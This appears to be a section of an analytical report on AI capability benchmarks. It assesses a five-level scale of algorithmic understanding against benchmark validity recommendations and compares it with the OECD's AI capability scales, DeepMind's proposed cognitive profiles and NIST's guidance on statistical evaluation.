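### Eight recommendations

Bean and colleagues turned their findings into eight recommendations, each with a short checklist. Here is how the five-level scale and its 2024 trial measure up:

| Recommendation | Result | Reason |
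|---|---|---|
| Define the phenomenon | Partly met | Each level has a formal definition, but the limits at Level 1 and the purpose of the understanding are open |
| Measure only the phenomenon | Partly met | Reid and Vempala tested the effect of a worked example in the prompt, but Python skill and the format of the networks can affect scores |
| Use a representative set of questions | Unmet | Two algorithms, with at most three different questions per level for each, can't represent algorithms in general |
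| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | Met | The survey is new and doesn't adapt an earlier benchmark, though some questions are textbook standards |
| Prepare for contamination | Partly met | Random numbers protect the calculations, but the other questions are public and there is no hidden set |
| Compare models statistically | Partly met | The trial has error bars and significance tests, but they don't cover the choice of questions |
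| Analyze the errors | Met | Reid and Vempala describe false counterexamples, needless hedges and faulty analogies, and count some of them |
| Justify construct validity | Partly met | The levels have a rationale in philosophy and education research, but no comparison with a practical task |

This is a good result by the standards of the field. The trial compared models with people and tested the differences statistically, and at most 16% of the reviewed benchmarks did both. The choice of questions is the trial's weakest point, but it is also the easiest to fix because improving it mostly takes effort.

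However, the recommendations omit some checks that a graded scale needs. They cover who the human raters were but not how often they agreed, whether the levels are in the right order, or whether scores mean the same thing for people and models. These omissions are understandable in advice for benchmarks that report a percentage, but a scale could satisfy all eight recommendations and still have a Level 4 that is easier than its Level 3.

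### Why some benchmarks catch on

GSM8K, SWE-bench Verified and ARC-AGI all became well known. In each ARC-AGI puzzle, the test-taker works out a rule from a few examples of colored grids and applies it to a new grid. The table compares the three benchmarks on features that might explain their success.

| | GSM8K | SWE-bench Verified | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of running | Easy: send a short word problem | Harder: set up the software for each project | Easy for the original puzzles |
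| Scoring | A program checks the final number | A program runs hidden tests | A program checks the grid |
| Room for improvement | Little left for the best models | Best score 80.9% when OpenAI dropped it | Top competition score 24% on the second version in 2025 |
| Backing | OpenAI researchers created it | OpenAI released it and reported scores | A contest with large prizes |

A benchmark doesn't have to be easy to run to be adopted, since developers set up SWE-bench Verified despite the effort it took. All three benchmarks are scored automatically. In Bean and colleagues' review, 81.3% of benchmarks at least partly used exact matching, while only 13.0% used human ratings. Chatbot Arena is an exception because people judge its answers, but they are unpaid.

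Human graders for the five-level scale would presumably have to be paid. If the language branches of Levels 4 and 5 had five questions each, a test on eight algorithms would produce 80 explanations per model. Two graders who each spent two minutes on every explanation would need more than five hours combined, and comparing ten versions of a model would take more than fifty.

Prize money can attract a lot of attention to a benchmark. According to ARC Prize (2024), the contest's organizer, 1,430 teams submitted 17,789 entries in 2024, and at least seven well-funded startups changed their priorities to work on the puzzles. The best score rose from 33% to 55.5%. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports 1,455 teams and 15,154 entries for the following year, on a harder version, and nearly twice as many research papers. The organizers have an interest in describing the contest as a success, but the number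 of entries is hard to dismiss. They have since moved on to a benchmark in which AI agents explore unfamiliar video games, some of them hidden (ARC Prize, 2026).

#### Whether validity explains adoption

The evidence for the three benchmarks is uneven. The ARC organizers tested the second version of their puzzles on people and found that every puzzle could be solved without training. This supports the claim that the puzzles don't require special knowledge, but it doesn't show what ability they do require. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K generally valid for grade-school mathematics, but they would add hidden questions, reworded questions and an analysis of errors. SWE-bench Verified had serious flaws in most of the tasks that OpenAI later audited, but developers reported scores on it anyway.

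Three popular benchmarks aren't enough to establish what makes a benchmark popular, because unpopular ones may have the same features. A better test would compare reuse across all 445 benchmarks in the review, of which about 238 came with evidence of validity and 207 didn't. For example, if other research groups had reused 30% of the benchmarks with evidence and 20% of those without, the 10-point difference would exceed its margin of error of about 8 points. Researchers would also have to allow for each benchmark's age, its subject and the fame of the institution that made it, since well-known laboratories may both validate their benchmarks more carefully and find users more easily.

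Adoption can also produce validity evidence. Scale AI's researchers wrote new problems to check GSM8K because so many people used it, and OpenAI had little reason to audit SWE-bench Verified before its scores became important. The van Hiele geometry test has had about forty years of this kind of attention. A test may stay unvalidated because few people use it, so anyone who wants proof of validity before using the five-level scale may not get it.

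Kearns points out that users care whether a model can do mathematics, not how it scores on a particular benchmark, and that combining many imperfect benchmarks should give a better estimate than any single one. On this view, the five-level scale could be useful without becoming the standard test. But averaging works only if the benchmarks have different flaws, and 42.6% of those in the review took at least some of their questions from earlier benchmarks. Errors in a popular test's answer key could therefore recur in several others, and averaging would not remove them.

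### The OECD's scales

In June 2025, the OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries, published a beta version of nine five-level scales of AI capability. The scales cover language, social interaction, problem solving, creativity, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and critical thinking, knowledge and memory, vision, manipulation of objects, and robotic intelligence.

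OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* describes how a core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment experts wrote the scales. They used formal tests where good ones existed and their own judgment elsewhere. Another 25 researchers reviewed the scales in late 2024. Level 1 covers problems that AI solved long ago, and at Level 5 an AI system can do everything people can do in the scale's domain.

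In November 2024, the experts rated the best AI systems at Level 3 for language, creativity, knowledge and vision, and at Level 2 for the other five. The OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* acknowledges that this narrow range is partly due to how the experts built the scales. They put what AI had already achieved at the lower levels and what it had not yet achieved at the upper ones. The OECD argues that the scales will stay stable because human abilities hardly change. That is true of Level 5, but the levels below it follow the order in which AI happened to develop, which might differ from the order in which a child would find them difficult.

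The five-level scale of algorithmic understanding has the advantage here because Reid and Vempala based its levels on tasks rather than on what GPT could do at the time.

The rule for assigning a level is also unclear. According to the methodology chapter, a system at a given level can robustly and reliably do everything the scale describes up to that level, but according to the overview, it needs only "most aspects" of the level. The difference affects the rating for language. Level 3 includes advanced logical reasoning, and the experts said language models could not reason analytically in a well-formed way and often made things up. They still gave the models a 3 because the models met most of the other requirements. Under the stricter rule, the rating would have been 2. An examiner placing students on the five-level scale would face the same choice with a student who meets two of the three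 criteria for an explanation.

The nine scales aren't fully consistent with each other either. Language models stop making things up only at Level 5 on the knowledge scale, and critical thinking appears at Level 5 on the language scale, but the ability to evaluate one's own knowledge critically appears at Level 3 on the metacognition scale. The OECD acknowledges this inconsistency and says it may need to harmonize the scales.

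#### Agreement and human comparisons

The overview gives a single level for each domain but doesn't report how often the experts agreed before they settled on it, so readers can't tell whether nearly every expert or only a slim majority chose Level 2 for problem solving. It would have been easy to collect independent ratings first and publish the spread.

The human comparisons are also inconsistent, because some scales compare AI with average people and others with experts. Many of the domains have no formal test that gives comparable results for people and AI. The small student sample in Reid and Vempala's trial is weak evidence, but the students and models at least answered largely the same questions.

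Criticism from outside the OECD seems scarce. The OECD says that many researchers may disagree with its ratings and with how it distributed capabilities across the levels. The strongest objection now is that the ratings are out of date. The Level 2 rating for problem solving describes AI in 2024, and AI systems have since produced the new algorithms for matrix multiplication and linear programming. The OECD planned a first update for early 2026, followed by monthly surveys of experts and new tests from 2027.

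The OECD has also started using the scales in its own research, mapping them to occupations to estimate which jobs AI could affect (OECD, 2026). This is weak evidence that others find the scales convincing, because the OECD made them. But an intergovernmental body, unlike two university researchers, can put a scale in front of policymakers before anyone has shown that its raters agree.

### DeepMind's cognitive profiles

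Google DeepMind proposed a different approach in March 2026. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) divides general intelligence into ten faculties, including memory, reasoning, attention and problem solving. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Like Reid and Vempala, Burnell and colleagues judge a system by what it can do, not by how it does it.

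Under their proposal, an AI system would take many hidden tests of each faculty, and an independent third party would check the tests and the results. A large sample of adults with at least a high-school education would take the same tests with the same instructions and tools. The system's score on each faculty would be the percentage of people it outperforms. These scores form a profile, so nobody has to show that reasoning comes before problem solving or that one level includes another.

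The percentages depend heavily on who is in the sample. If 3% of the adults had studied algorithms, a model could outperform 97% of the sample on Euclid's algorithm and still do worse than everyone who had studied the subject. A school that wanted an algorithms tutor would need a comparison with algorithms students. Measuring high percentiles also requires a large sample. In a sample of 200, only about two people will score above the 99th percentile, so one person's unusually good or bad day could noticeably shift it.

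Burnell and colleagues chose this percentile partly because the uncertainty around the best score in a sample is hard to quantify. The OECD had called an earlier DeepMind definition of superhuman AI (outperforming 100% of people on all tasks) too abstract to measure in practice.

So far this is a plan. The paper contains no human results or figures for agreement between graders, and its example profiles are of hypothetical systems. Burnell and colleagues say that existing tests are not good enough, especially for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a contest with $200,000 in prizes for new tests of those four faculties and of executive functions, such as planning. In *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, a participant, zxsimon, describes winning a prize for a test of executive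 functions. A prize-winning test still needs a study of whether it works.

Questions about algorithms would fit best under reasoning or problem solving, but neither was among the five contest categories. The proposal does contain a useful rule for such questions, which is that if a model can run code during the test, the people it is compared with should be able to as well.

### What official guidance covers

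Official bodies have begun to publish advice on running benchmarks. NIST released a draft in January 2026 and took comments until the end of March. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers choosing and running benchmarks and reporting the results, and following it is voluntary. In its *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), Princeton University asks NIST to treat the reliability of AI systems as an objective in its own right. The international guidance from NAAIMES (2026), the network of government AI institutes, doesn't cover how to build an evaluation or interpret its results, which is what someone developing the five-level scale would most need to know.

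NIST's work on statistics is more useful for this purpose. Its *New Report*, from February 2026, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on the questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is how well it would do on all similar questions. Suppose a model answers ten Level 4a questions thirty times each and gets 70% right overall, but its success rate varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. The margin of error is about 4 points for its benchmark accuracy and about 19 points for its generalized accuracy, because ten questions are a small sample however often the model answers them. The claim that a model "understands Euclid's algorithm at Level 4" is about generalized accuracy.

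NIST recommends generalized linear mixed models for estimating generalized accuracy more precisely. Like the Rasch model, these estimate a difficulty for each question and an ability for each AI model, but they can also separate variation between questions from variation in a model's answers to the same question. A group of language models averaged about 83% on two sets of reasoning tasks. The models tended to get a given question about simple tables consistently right or consistently wrong, while their answers to the same question varied more when they had to judge logical arguments. A model at 80% on Level 4a could likewise always fail the same fifth of the questions, which a teacher would treat as a gap in understanding, or slip on any question a fifth of the time, which a teacher would treat as carelessness.

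NIST also found that the difficulty labels in GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for 22 language models. The typical difficulty was almost the same for questions that their writers had labeled undergraduate, graduate and expert. The writers may have misjudged the difficulty even for people, or models may find different questions hard than people do. In either case, a Level 5 question on a scale of algorithmic understanding isn't necessarily harder than a Level 3 question, so difficulty has to be measured separately for people and models.

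NIST may also offer a way to run a hidden version of the scale. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes a program, launched in July 2026, that tests models on unseen data and is open to datasets from outside providers. It starts with models that handle both images and text. Ford-Fulkerson questions with drawn networks might eventually suit the program, but written explanations would still need graders.

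### Use of the five-level scale since 2024

Hardly anyone seems to have used Reid and Vempala's scale, either to repeat the survey or to test later models. Neither the OECD's overview nor the main text of DeepMind's framework mentions it. Later tests of algorithmic skill, such as AlgBench and DSR-Bench, report average scores instead of levels. Citations are weak evidence of reuse, because a paper can cite the definition of understanding without using the test.

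Most of the reasons for this could be practical, so it doesn't show that the scale is bad. The survey is short, so there is little for another benchmark to borrow. People have to grade the explanations, no large organization promotes the scale, and the published results are for models that developers have long since replaced. Researchers who want to rank current models can get a score more easily elsewhere.

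Some of this would be easy to change. A free program could generate and grade all the questions that don't need a human grader, at almost no cost per model. Other researchers could use that part of the scale immediately and add the explanation questions when they had human graders. But they might never add them, and the automatic part could become known as a test of algorithmic understanding without requiring any explanation of an algorithm.
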